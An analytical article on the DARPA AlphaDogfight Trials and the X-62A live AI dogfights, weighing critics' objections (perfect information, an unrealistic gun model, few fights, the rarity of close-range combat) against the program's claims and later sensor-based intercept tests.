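# How realistic were the AlphaDogfight and X-62A AI dogfights? The criticisms and the replies

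## The two sets of dogfights and what was claimed for them

The AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62A dogfights were two stages of a US research effort to have software fly fighter aircraft in close combat. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology for the military, led both. In August 2020, an artificial intelligence (AI) program beat an Air Force F-16 pilot in a simulator by five fights to none. In September 2023, AI programs flew a real jet, a modified F-16 called the X-62A, in mock combat against F-16s with human pilots. Critics have doubted that either event much resembled real air combat. Whether they are right depends partly on what happened and partly on what DARPA and the Air Force said it proved.

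A dogfight is combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Pilots train for it by learning basic fighter maneuvers. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), the purpose of these maneuvers is to get behind the enemy aircraft in a favorable position. Speed and altitude both matter. A pilot who comes in too fast overshoots and ends up in front of the opponent's gun.

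In these dogfights, an AI agent is the program that flies the aircraft. It takes in data such as the two aircraft's positions and speeds, and returns commands for the stick, rudder and throttle.

Many of the agents learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error on a very large scale. The agent tries an action, and the simulator returns the new situation and a positive or negative reward. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action, to maximize the total reward over a whole fight.

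### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA announced its Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) in May 2019. The AlphaDogfight Trials were a limited preliminary contest, meant to reduce the risk of the larger program and to attract developers who did not usually work for the military. DARPA chose eight teams, one of which had four people: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science (EpiSci), the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

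The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, its engineers DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe a system that combined JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly, with APL's own software, so teams had to supply only the agent. The simulator ran much faster than real time, which suited reinforcement learning because an agent could fight many duels in a short time.

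APL also wrote opponents for the teams to practice against. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. A more capable one chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot. The strongest, "AlphaMav0", learned without human input by fighting stored copies of its earlier versions. Whenever the newest version won often enough, APL's software added it to the pool of opponents and training continued.

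The first trial was on November 19–21, 2019, with simulated F-15s. The second, on January 28–30, 2020, used the F-16 and a harder APL opponent, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020). DARPA's later announcement of the result puts the first trial in October 2019, but this earlier notice and APL's account both give November. In both trials the teams fought only APL's agents. The pandemic delayed the final from April to August, and APL used the delay to hold a scrimmage in May in which the teams' agents fought one another.

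APL hosted the final online on August 18–20, 2020, and staged it like a televised sport, with commentators in a studio. The recording has since passed 440,000 views. The teams spent a day fighting APL's agents and a day fighting each other in a round robin, and the top four then met in a knockout. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 and then Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes Lockheed's entry, in which one policy chose from moment to moment among several others, each trained for a different part of the fight.

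Heron's agent then fought a human pilot, known publicly by the call sign "Banger", five times. Banger was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and flew using a virtual-reality headset. The fights took place at different altitudes, and each started with neither side at an advantage. The agent won all five. DeMay and colleagues report that it won with quick, very accurate gun attacks at the merge, the moment when two approaching fighters meet and pass. Banger survived the early merges only in the last fight, by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the turn.

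APL says the trials set out to test whether an AI algorithm could learn air combat within visual range, whether the government could engage a diverse set of companies, including some outside the usual defense contractors, and whether a novel program structure could speed up the development of new AI technologies. The second and third questions are about how the Pentagon buys technology. In the organizers' write-up, DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three. They report that after four months the leading agents were already flying something that resembled basic fighter maneuvers, and that by the final most teams could handle offensive, defensive and neutral positions. They add that the top agents beat expert pilots "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information", which concedes the best-known objection to the 5–0 result.

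### The X-62A flights

DARPA had planned to move its agents from simulation to small-scale aircraft, then to a full-sized fighter. It skipped the small-scale aircraft, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The X-62A VISTA made this possible. It is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft. An agent sends commands to the jet much as it would to a simulated model, and safety pilots aboard can disengage the agent.

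Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, against simulated opponents. The agents came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, a defense company that had bought Heron Systems in 2021. The program involved a wider range of organizations than the 2020 contest. A team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined ACE in 2022. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that within six months the team had trained a new type of neural network to fly live. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* lists Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, Calspan, Cubic, the University of Iowa and two MIT laboratories among the program's supporters.

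The official count is 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Accounts differ on whether that count includes the dogfights against humans. The Air Force's own announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives 21 as the total for the work, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts 21 missions before the dogfights began. The discrepancy is minor, but on either account the 21 test flights were not 21 dogfights with a human opponent.

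Those dogfights took place over a couple of weeks in September 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. The X-62A flew defensively at first, then offensively, then in nose-to-nose engagements, where the two aircraft approach each other roughly head-on. Some fights began with one side at a disadvantage. DARPA and the Air Force made the dogfights public in April 2024 but did not disclose who had won. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the flights as the "first-ever in-air tests" of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range.

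One speed quoted in the announcement has caused confusion. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the test pilot school's deputy commandant, said in a DARPA video that in the nose-to-nose engagements "we got as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". The Washington Times (2024) took this as the X-62A's own speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine went further, reporting that the jet flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. Smithsonian Magazine (2024) wrote of aircraft "flying at one another at 1,200 mph", which could mean either the speed of each aircraft or the speed at which they closed on each other.

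Karlen did not use the term "closing speed", but the figure is almost certainly the rate at which the gap between the two jets shrank. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 600 mph each close at 1,200 mph. This fits the one flight for which a reporter's figures exist, a later mock dogfight that Copp (2024) covered in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*. In that flight, the X-62A flew at more than 550 mph, pulled five times the force of gravity (5 g) and came within 1,000 feet of the other F-16.

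An aircraft speed of 1,200 mph is not impossible, since Edwards Air Force Base's *X62A Vista* lists a top speed of 1,350 mph at altitude, but it would make for a very odd dogfight. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g√(n² − 1)), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and n the load on the aircraft in multiples of g. At 1,200 mph and 5 g, the radius is about 3.7 miles, so a full circle would be more than seven miles across. At 600 mph, the radius is a quarter of that, a little under a mile. A closing speed of 1,200 mph is still impressive, since two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in just over a second.

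### What the program claimed

ACE's stated aim was to build pilots' trust in AI. DARPA's launch announcement, *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), describes handing dogfighting to AI as "less about dogfighting" than about giving pilots confidence that AI can handle a demanding fight. DARPA's program page, *ACE*, says that a pilot who trusted the software with the flying would be able to act as a mission commander and direct several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. At the University of Iowa, researchers tried to gauge that trust by recording test pilots' physiological responses as they flew in L-29 jet trainers fitted with sensors.

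By the time of the X-62A flights, officials were using the word "trust" somewhat differently. Col. James Valpiani, then the commandant of the test pilot school, told reporters that trust in ACE meant the agent complied with established norms of safe and ethical flying while achieving its objectives in the fight, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Testers can check whether the agent flies this way. A pilot's confidence ought to go along with that kind of flying, but a pilot can be confident in a bad system, so evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the other.

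Coverage of the two events tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that an agent can win a simulated gun duel, that an agent can fly a real fighter safely in close maneuvers, and that AI can win air combat.

DARPA claimed to have shown that an agent can win a simulated duel. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program manager, Col. Dan Javorsek, said that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment", and that the goal had been to earn the respect of fighter pilots. APL's wording was looser. The summary at the top of its article describes AI agents surpassing "the performance of human experts", which is a broad conclusion to draw from a public match of five fights against one pilot.

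The main claim for the X-62A was about safe flight in a real jet, and in its most careful form it was narrower than the headlines. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, told reporters that the purpose was to establish a way of showing "that we can safely test these AI agents" in air combat conditions. Strictly, that is a claim about a test method, which included a human ready to take over. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that concluding from the program that the jet can dogfight "misses the point", because the dogfight was a problem chosen so that testing of AI in the air could begin. DARPA (2026) made a stronger claim in its July 2026 announcement of AI flights on a standard F-16, stating that the X-62A had "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight". That statement is about piloting and does not claim that the agent won.

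The program did not claim that its AI could win air combat in general. In that same announcement Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and a DARPA program manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in modern warfare and how far anyone could trust it there. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that agents have since flown 27 intercepts of airborne targets using data from an infrared sensor. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* calls AI-flown mock dogfights routine, but describes the next step as combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft fire missiles at targets too distant for the pilot to see.

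The bigger claim came mostly from people close to the program. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, said in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that his company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements and is "superhuman", but he didn't say against whom or under what rules. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, included a large qualification when he said in December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed against uncrewed combat, that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test".

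DARPA also bears some responsibility for people treating the score as the finding. In its 2019 launch announcement, it began with AI's victories at chess, Go and poker, then said that no AI could yet outduel a human in a fighter jet. That framing, and the later broadcast of a match between an AI and a human pilot, encouraged people to focus on who won.

The critics make four main complaints. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials had perfect information, meaning exact, noise-free data on both aircraft, which a pilot in combat never has. Dogfights within visual range are now rare, so skill at them may have little bearing on who would win a modern air battle. The government has withheld the results of the X-62A dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell how well the agents fought. Finally, the X-62A flew under tight constraints. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, by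 an Air Force test pilot, lists real-world sensors, contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries among the things its tests lacked.

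## Perfect information and the rules of the simulated contest

The complaint about perfect information is the easiest of the four to check, because Lockheed Martin's engineers published a list of what the simulator supplied. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, agents had exact data on their own aircraft and on the opponent's: its position, velocity and orientation, how fast its orientation was changing, and its health, a score that fell as it took hits. The simulator modeled no sensor noise, and an agent could read the data and issue new commands 50 times per simulated second.

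In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Maj. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, says the most difficult part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing. Pilots watch the opponent for "minute changes in their lift-vector", which reveal its next move. The lift vector points roughly out of the top of the aircraft, so it swings when the aircraft rolls. The agents received the opponent's roll angle and roll rate as exact numbers and could never lose sight of the other jet.

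The critics' premise is true, and APL concedes it. Critics base two separate arguments on it, and a reply to one may not answer the other. The first is that the match was unfair to Banger. The second is that an agent trained on perfect data would fight much worse with real sensors.

### Was the match fair to the pilot?

John Venable, a former Air Force F-16 pilot, told the news site Insider after the match that it was "gamed to a point where you can't beat it", because the agent appeared to have information it would lack in the real world. Guy Snodgrass, a former Navy pilot and TOPGUN instructor, objected that the agent had trained in exactly this environment while the pilot had to fight in virtual-reality goggles, so the human was "playing the AI's game". Ben Bell, who co-led Heron's work on the agent, agreed that the set-up put the pilot at a disadvantage.

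APL had tried to deal with this. DeMay and colleagues write that the pilot's headset provided information "intended to match the information given to the AI agent". It displayed the range to the opponent, the closure rate, the relative altitude, both aircraft's health and an enlarged stick figure of the enemy aircraft. An icon pointed toward the opponent whenever it was out of view, and a red overlay flashed when the opponent was scoring hits, neither of which a pilot would have in a real fight.

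Still, pilots read gauges one or two at a time, and each glance takes attention from the opponent. The agent received every value 50 times a second and could move the stick just as often. The display therefore gave the pilot some of the information the agent had, but did little to help the pilot use that information as quickly.

The AI's speed was not obviously unfair, since a computer would have it in a real cockpit too, and the contest was partly a test of whether such speed wins fights. In Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot in a simulated fighter jet*, Banger says technology thinks and reacts faster than a human "in a precise, pristine environment". Unlike the speed, that pristine environment came from the simulator.

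The simulation helped the human pilot in one way, because it didn't reproduce g-forces. Cmdr. Colin Price, who commanded a Navy F/A-18 squadron, analyzed the match for The War Zone and noted that both aircraft spent a long time turning at 9 g in the last fight. In a real jet, a pilot has to tense the legs and abdomen and control every breath to stay conscious at that load. Price once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. A real fight would have put this strain on Banger but not on the agent.

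The fairness argument is therefore weaker than it first looks. But if APL had built a perfect display and Banger had absorbed all of it instantly, the match would have been fair and nobody would yet know how the agent would do without perfect information.

### The gun and the head-on pass

How much the exact data mattered depends on how the simulator scored a hit. It fired no bullets. Instead, an aircraft took damage for as long as it was inside the other's weapons engagement zone, a cone extending from the nose and covering distances of 500 to 3,000 feet. The cone was 2° wide, so an attacker had to keep its nose within 1° of the opponent. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

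(3000 − d) / 2500

which comes to 0.4 per second at 2,000 feet and 1 per second at 500 feet.

A cone this narrow requires accurate position data. At 2,000 feet, a sideways error of 35 feet in the opponent's position shifts the aim by 1°, enough to move a centered shot to the edge of the cone. At 500 feet, an error of just under 9 feet does the same.

The weapon was also easier to aim than a real gun. Pressman calls it "essentially a laser beam" in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (*Fortune*, 2020). Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target, and Price describes continuously solving for range, lead and the plane in which the target is moving. In the simulator, it was enough to point at the target's current position. DARPA's Justin Mock credited the agent with "superhuman aiming ability" in *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight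 Simulation* (Breaking Defense, 2020), but some of that ability came from the exact data and the simplified gun.

The effect of one pass depends on how much health an aircraft started with, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* doesn't give that figure. The natural reading is 1, which would make a shot from the closest range fatal in exactly one second. That fits the match, in which Heron's agent needed about three gun attacks per kill. It fits less well with the engineers' remark that some training fights ended a single step after the first hit, since a step lasts a fiftieth of a second and should remove at most 2% of full health. The calculations that follow assume a value of 1 and are based on the published formula, not on measurements from the fights.

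Two jets flying straight at each other at 500 mph each, about the speed reported for the match, close at 1,467 feet per second. They cross the 2,500 feet of the zone in about 1.7 seconds, and an agent gets about 85 updates in that time. With perfect aim, an attacker would remove a fraction of the opponent's health equal to 1250/v over the whole pass, where v is the closing speed in feet per second. At this speed, that is about 85%. If each jet slowed to about 425 mph, a single pass with perfect aim would be fatal.

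Since the fights started with neither side ahead, an early head-on pass was likely, and an agent that aimed well could nearly finish the fight there. Heron built its agent around this tactic. Bell told Sandboxx News that if the agent has "a 51% chance of scoring a kill" on its way into a neutral merge, it takes that chance.

The final against Lockheed Martin's agent was largely a contest over these passes. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits but lost 16–4, because its hits came from farther away. It tended to break off its attack at about 800 feet, while Heron's kept closing in. By the formula, the last 300 feet of the zone account for about 23% of the damage available in a pass, and Lockheed's agent missed that chance when it broke off early. In most fights Lockheed's agent did not survive the first exchange, and Heron's agent came out with little health left. When Lockheed's agent did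 survive, it could usually get into a good position and hold it.

Pilots do not practice this tactic. Training rules forbid forward-quarter gunshots (shots at an aircraft coming roughly head-on) because two jets pointing their guns at each other may well collide. Price adds that, as a result, most pilots don't habitually take the shot in combat either. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart, whereas Heron's agent sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent. In combat, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may also fly into the wreckage.

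The training rule on its own is a weak objection to the result, because it exists to keep pilots alive in practice and an enemy need not respect it. The tactic didn't surprise Banger either, who had watched the earlier fights and tried to evade it. Anyone who wants to apply the result should worry more about how attractive the simulator made the shot. Price thinks that for a human it would be "a low probability shot" even without the ban. In the simulator, the shooter had exact data and a gun that needed no lead. A fight ended when an aircraft ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, or after 300 seconds, and the published rules include no collision penalty and no debris.

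Whether the tactic is reckless also depends on the aircraft using it. A 51% chance of a kill, with a large chance of dying in the attempt, is a very bad trade for a pilot, but it might be a good one for a cheap drone attacking an expensive fighter. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to value its own safety more, but it would then be a different agent from the one that won 5–0. The live flights of 2023 did not test the tactic at such close range. MeriTalk gives 2,000 feet as the closest approach in the nose-to-nose engagements, and only 16% of the damage in a simulated pass occurs beyond that distance.

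Price was impressed by the agent's efficient use of energy as well as its aiming. A fighter's speed and altitude are a store of energy that hard turns use up. Pilots have to keep scanning their instruments to avoid wasting it, but a program can track it constantly. If the 2020 agents had any skill ready for a real cockpit, it was probably this one. Perfect information helped least with it, because managing energy depends mostly on data about the agent's own aircraft, and a real jet measures its own speed, altitude and load.

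### What five wins can support

The agent beat Banger 5–0, but five fights are too few to estimate its win rate precisely. If the fights were independent and the agent had the same chance p of winning each one, it would win all five with probability p⁵, which equals 2.5% when p is about 0.48. The usual 95% confidence interval for its win rate therefore runs from about 48% to 100%, while a one-sided 95% lower bound is about 55%. An evenly matched agent would win all five fights about once in 32 tries, which is unlikely, but not so unlikely that the score alone settles whether the agent was better than Banger.

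The fights weren't really independent, either. Banger learned from each loss and changed tactics for the fifth fight, which lasted longer. By Price's count, the agent had 15 valid gun employments and Banger had none, which is stronger evidence than the score. Hits within the same fight aren't independent, but a pilot who was the agent's equal would surely have scored at least once. In that simulator and under those rules, the agent was clearly better than Banger. It might have done differently against other pilots, and DARPA planned to take the simulator to Nellis Air Force Base so that more of them could try.

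In a second match, which got much less attention, Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. It took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side and exploited the pilot's mistakes. Pooling the two matches gives ten wins out of ten, which would raise the lower bound to about 69%, but that treats two differently built agents as one.

The second match shows that the result did not depend on something peculiar to Heron's agent, because the runner-up, which had just lost the final by 12 kills, also won every fight against an expert pilot. This could mean that several teams had learned to dogfight very well, but a critic could equally take it to mean that the simulator suited software so well that any good agent would beat any human. Both explanations fit the scores, and more fights in the same simulator would not help to choose between them.

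### From perfect data to real sensors

Javorsek, the DARPA program manager, was cautious about the result in 2020, saying that it came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), Javorsek said that "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed." Javorsek had noticed peculiar behavior in the fights and suggested that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. This concern goes further than the complaint about perfect information, because an agent that learns by trial and error can come to rely on any quirk of its simulator, and noisier data would not necessarily prevent this.

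David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, was less careful than others there. Two days before the agent fought a human, he opened the competition by announcing that the tools were "now ready for weapons systems designers".

Snodgrass put the case against transfer most strongly, predicting that the same algorithm in a real dogfight "would have crashed and burned pretty quick". Lockheed's engineers had already run into a mild form of the problem in the simulator. When they moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. These differences compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss, or a loss into a win. The team dealt with this by cutting the agent's input data to six decimal places and its commands to two. The episode shows how easily a small discrepancy could change the outcome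 of a fight, and errors in real sensors are far larger than a millionth. But because the changes went both ways, it doesn't show that noise would make an agent worse on average. The engineers listed imperfect information and estimated knowledge among the things to add to the simulation next.

Nobody put the 2020 algorithm into a jet unchanged, so Snodgrass's prediction was never directly tested. Later agents flew the X-62A without crashing it, but they didn't have to find their opponent. Hefron, the ACE manager, told The War Zone that the team had added pods to both the X-62A and the human-flown F-16. The pods formed a data link that passed "state information" between the aircraft, and the X-62A's systems made it available to the agents. Hefron anticipated the complaint that this was just piping "truth data" to the agent. A real data link has delays and errors, so the agents presumably had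 to cope with messier data than in 2020. Even so, the F-16 was helping to report its own position, which an enemy aircraft would not do.

Chase Kohler, the chief spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, later gave a slightly different account. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, he says that in the earlier dogfights human operators locked onto the targets while the AI flew the plane. Perhaps a person selected the target and the data link supplied its position. Either way, the flights tested how well an agent could maneuver with good information about the other aircraft, but not how it would get that information in combat.

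The program's best answer on that point is the 27 infrared intercepts that the X-62A flew over eight flights in April 2026, under the name HAVE HEAT. The jet carried a Legion Pod, a Lockheed Martin sensor that detects and tracks the heat of other aircraft. An AI agent used the live data to fly the jet into position against a T-38, a crewed training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes the flights as a move from simulated target data to on-board sensors. According to Kohler, this time the AI also locked onto the targets itself.

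This is progress on the weakest part of the earlier tests, because the target no longer had to report its position. However, an intercept is much easier than a dogfight. The pilot or agent only has to reach a useful position relative to another aircraft, which is roughly where a dogfight would begin. In a dogfight, the opponent turns as hard as it can to spoil that position. It moves above, beside and behind the attacker, where a sensor with a limited field of view may lose it, and the attacker then has to guess where it went. The announcements do not mention the T-38 trying to escape. They also do not give the number of attempts, so the success rate behind the 27 intercepts is unknown.

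An infrared sensor measures direction well, which is most of what aiming requires, but unlike a radar, it does not measure distance directly. The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with the PhantomStrike, a radar made by the defense company RTX. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes it as part of an upgrade that also brings more computing capacity and modern data links. The test wing expects to finish the installation, the ground tests and a few limited flights by the end of 2026, and to run more elaborate tests in early 2027.

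D'Urso reports that when the Air Force first asked companies about a radar in August 2024, it wanted machine learning not only to process the raw data but also to control the radar directly, including in ways that no human operator could. An agent would then have to decide where to look as well as how to fly. DARPA's follow-on program, AI Reinforcements (AIR), is to address the same difficulty with several aircraft at once. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* lists among the program's planned subjects "partial observability", the technical term for having to act when part of the situation is hidden.

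## Whether close-range dogfighting still matters

Better sensors would not answer the critics' second complaint, which is that the program tested a kind of fight that hardly ever happens. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most modern air combat takes place beyond visual range.
2. The AI agents fought only within visual range.
3. Skill within visual range is poor evidence of skill beyond it.
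4. So the results are poor evidence of how AI would do in modern air combat.

Critics rarely spell out the claim about skill, though most of the real disagreement is about it. Christopher Bassler, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, focuses on how air combat has changed. In CSBA's *The Future of Air Warfare*, Bassler calls one-on-one gun dogfights "increasingly a relic" and extends the point to short-range missiles. When DARPA announced ACE in 2019, more than a year before the match against Banger, it had already said that dogfighting "should be rare in the future".

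### How rare dogfights have become

The usual source for the numbers is another CSBA study, *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat* (Stillion, 2015), which compiled 1,467 kills of fixed-wing aircraft between 1965 and 2013. Guns account for 520 of them, but 490 of those came before November 1973. Of the 498 kills after the Yom Kippur War that year, pilots scored 440 (88%) with missiles and only 30 with guns. In most of the other 28, the losing aircraft flew into the ground. The last time in the data that one combat jet shot down another with a gun was in May 1988, when an Iranian F-4E hit an Iraqi Su-22M.

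Many of these kills are probably not real, because pilots overclaim. Over several months of the Korean War, American F-86 pilots claimed to have shot down 45 Russian-flown MiG-15s, but only 19 were lost. Stillion accepts that the true total may be less than half of the 1,467 but argues that each weapon's share of the kills should still be about right. That seems fair, unless pilots overclaim more with one weapon than with another.

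The figures leave little doubt about guns, but the 88% of kills made by missile did not necessarily happen beyond visual range, since a pilot can also fire a missile at an opponent in plain view. Golan (2015), a blogger who reviewed the CSBA study, cites a 1986 count by Col. James Burton for the Air Force. Of 407 missile kills since 1960, Burton credited only four to missiles fired from beyond visual range. That number may be too low. Stillion credits Iranian F-14 crews with 62 kills in the 1980s using the Phoenix, a missile with a range of over 100 nautical miles, though the evidence for these claims comes largely from interviews with the crews.

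The 1991 Gulf War is the best-documented case. By Stillion's count, 16 of the 33 engagements between fixed-wing aircraft took place beyond visual range. In those, American pilots launched their missiles from an average of 10 nautical miles. Hard maneuvering occurred in only four or five of the 33 engagements (Stillion's figures differ slightly). Stillion finds that long-range engagements produced most of the kills in the two decades before the study, but the database has only 59 kills from 1990 onward, more than half of them from the Gulf War.

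The change took so long partly because pilots could not tell at long range whether an aircraft was hostile. American fighters over Vietnam already carried missiles that could reach beyond visual range, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder looked the same on radar as an enemy. Crews therefore closed in to look, and they made two confirmed long-range kills in the whole war. In 1991, crews on American radar planes could watch Iraqi jets take off and declare them hostile, so fighter pilots could fire without seeing them. Long-range combat still depends on identifying targets from a distance. If that fails, or if the rules of engagement require a pilot to see the target, the fight moves back to close range.

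The largest recent air battle took place at long range. In the early hours of May 7, 2025, India struck sites in Pakistan, and Pakistani fighters responded. In *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*, Shah and Patel (2025) describe an hour-long battle in darkness that experts estimate involved about 110 aircraft. Pakistani officials told them that a Chinese-made PL-15 missile hit an Indian Rafale fighter from about 200 km away, and Indian officials put the distance even higher. Modern War Institute (2025), a research center at West Point, puts the missile exchanges at up to 100 miles (160 km), but agrees that there were no traditional dogfights.

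The losses are still disputed, but none of the claims describes a dogfight. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian jets, and Modern War Institute reports independent confirmation of at least two. The Wire's *Long-Range Export Version of Chinese Missile Led to Loss of Indian Aircraft* cites an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which used images from India to verify the loss of one Rafale. India's air chief later claimed six Pakistani aircraft and, according to Janes, credited kills to ground-based S-400 missiles.

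This was only one battle, though, and neither side's jets crossed into the other's airspace, so they had little chance to meet at close range. Two air forces fighting over the same territory might well get closer. Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Shah and Patel that the winner was the side with "the best situational awareness", meaning the better picture of where everyone was. The importance of situational awareness is a more serious problem for the 2020 result than distance is, because the simulator simply gave the agent a perfect picture.

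The claim that most air combat now happens beyond visual range is therefore probably true, though the data supporting it are thinner than people's confidence suggests. The claim that AI fought only at close range is true of the AlphaDogfight Trials and the 2023 dogfights, but not of everything the X-62A has flown. In December 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory's (AFRL) own agents flew the jet in one-on-one engagements beyond visual range against a simulated opponent. The laboratory didn't give the results in its announcement.

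### What pilots still get from it

In The War Zone, the Navy squadron commander Colin Price calls the argument that the dogfight is dead "a tired one" and points out that Navy pilots still train for dogfights constantly. The argument was badly wrong in Vietnam, where many American F-4s had no built-in gun. Prewar tests had suggested that radar-guided Sparrow missiles would succeed 71% of the time and heat-seeking Sidewinders 65%, but from 1965 to 1968 the actual rates were 8% and 15%. By 1991, according to Stillion, the Air Force's rates had risen to 51% and 67%, so missile unreliability, the main reason the argument failed in Vietnam, is a much weaker objection now.

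Price is more convincing in saying that aircrew can still end up in a close fight for several reasons, and that missiles do not always guide or explode as they should. Close fights made up four or five of the 33 engagements, or 12–15%, which is too many for an air force to neglect when the loser may die. Modern War Institute calls close combat a "contingency", a sign that something has probably gone wrong, but pilots also practice for engine failures even though those are rare.

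However, the close fights that remain may not look much like those in the 2020 simulator contest, where each aircraft had only a gun. With a modern helmet sight, a pilot can fire a heat-seeking missile at any opponent in view, even one behind the aircraft. Stillion expects that both sides would often launch a missile, that losses would be close to one for one, and that capable opponents would therefore avoid such fights. Price calls guns-only dogfighting the "true sport" of fighter pilots, and says that pilots in training often celebrate gun footage before learning in the debrief that they had taken a missile shot much earlier.

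Some of the agent's skill would still be useful in a missile fight. Price stresses that the goal at the merge is to get the first shot, and is fairly confident that an AI could take a valid missile shot faster than a human with the same data. Holding the nose within 1° of the target would matter less. Bassler suggests putting the skill into the missile, which can already pull far more g than a fighter and could use AI to chase a dodging target. If that is right, the trials could be useful even if fighters never dogfight again.

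Price also defends dogfighting as general training. It teaches pilots to manage energy and weapons under physical strain, and Price has "yet to meet" an above-average dogfighter who struggles with other missions. DARPA made a similar point in 2019, calling dogfighting a "crucible" for new pilots. This makes sense for people, who carry their judgment and composure from one task to the next. But Heron's agent had learned from billions of simulated dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, and had no practice at anything else. Good human dogfighters' skill at other missions is no reason to expect the same of an agent like that.

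### An easy problem or a first step

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, was harsher than Bassler. In FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*, she called the match "totally AI theater" and suspected that DARPA chose dogfighting because it is cool and relatively easy to program. Ian McCulloh, the chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, called this an "oversimplification", arguing that another example of a machine outperforming a human would motivate wider research. His argument defends the publicity but hardly contradicts the charge of theater.

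Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office behind ACE, gave a better answer. He told Aviation Week that DARPA wanted "a closed-world problem" because an algorithm can learn that kind of problem well. In a dogfight, the two aircraft obey known physics and there is a clear winner. He added that managing a larger battle is the kind of problem that is "still a long way off" for machines.

This concedes a good part of Cummings's point. "Easy" is too strong, since the agents struggled even to fly the aircraft at the first trial in November 2019, and Heron later trained its agent for about five weeks against a league of 102 others. But Grayson and Cummings agree that DARPA picked a problem that suited AI, and disagree about whether that was a fault. Researchers normally start with a problem they have some hope of solving, and Bassler thinks DARPA chose appropriately. Cummings calls this kind of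 developmental work "critical", and hoped that something "truly DARPA-hard" would follow. On that view, DARPA would have been at fault only if it had presented the easier problem as the harder one.

Grayson's answer makes it harder to argue that success at dogfighting carries over to managing battles. If AI does well at dogfights because they are closed problems, and badly at managing battles because those are open problems, then winning a dogfight is weak evidence that it can manage a battle.

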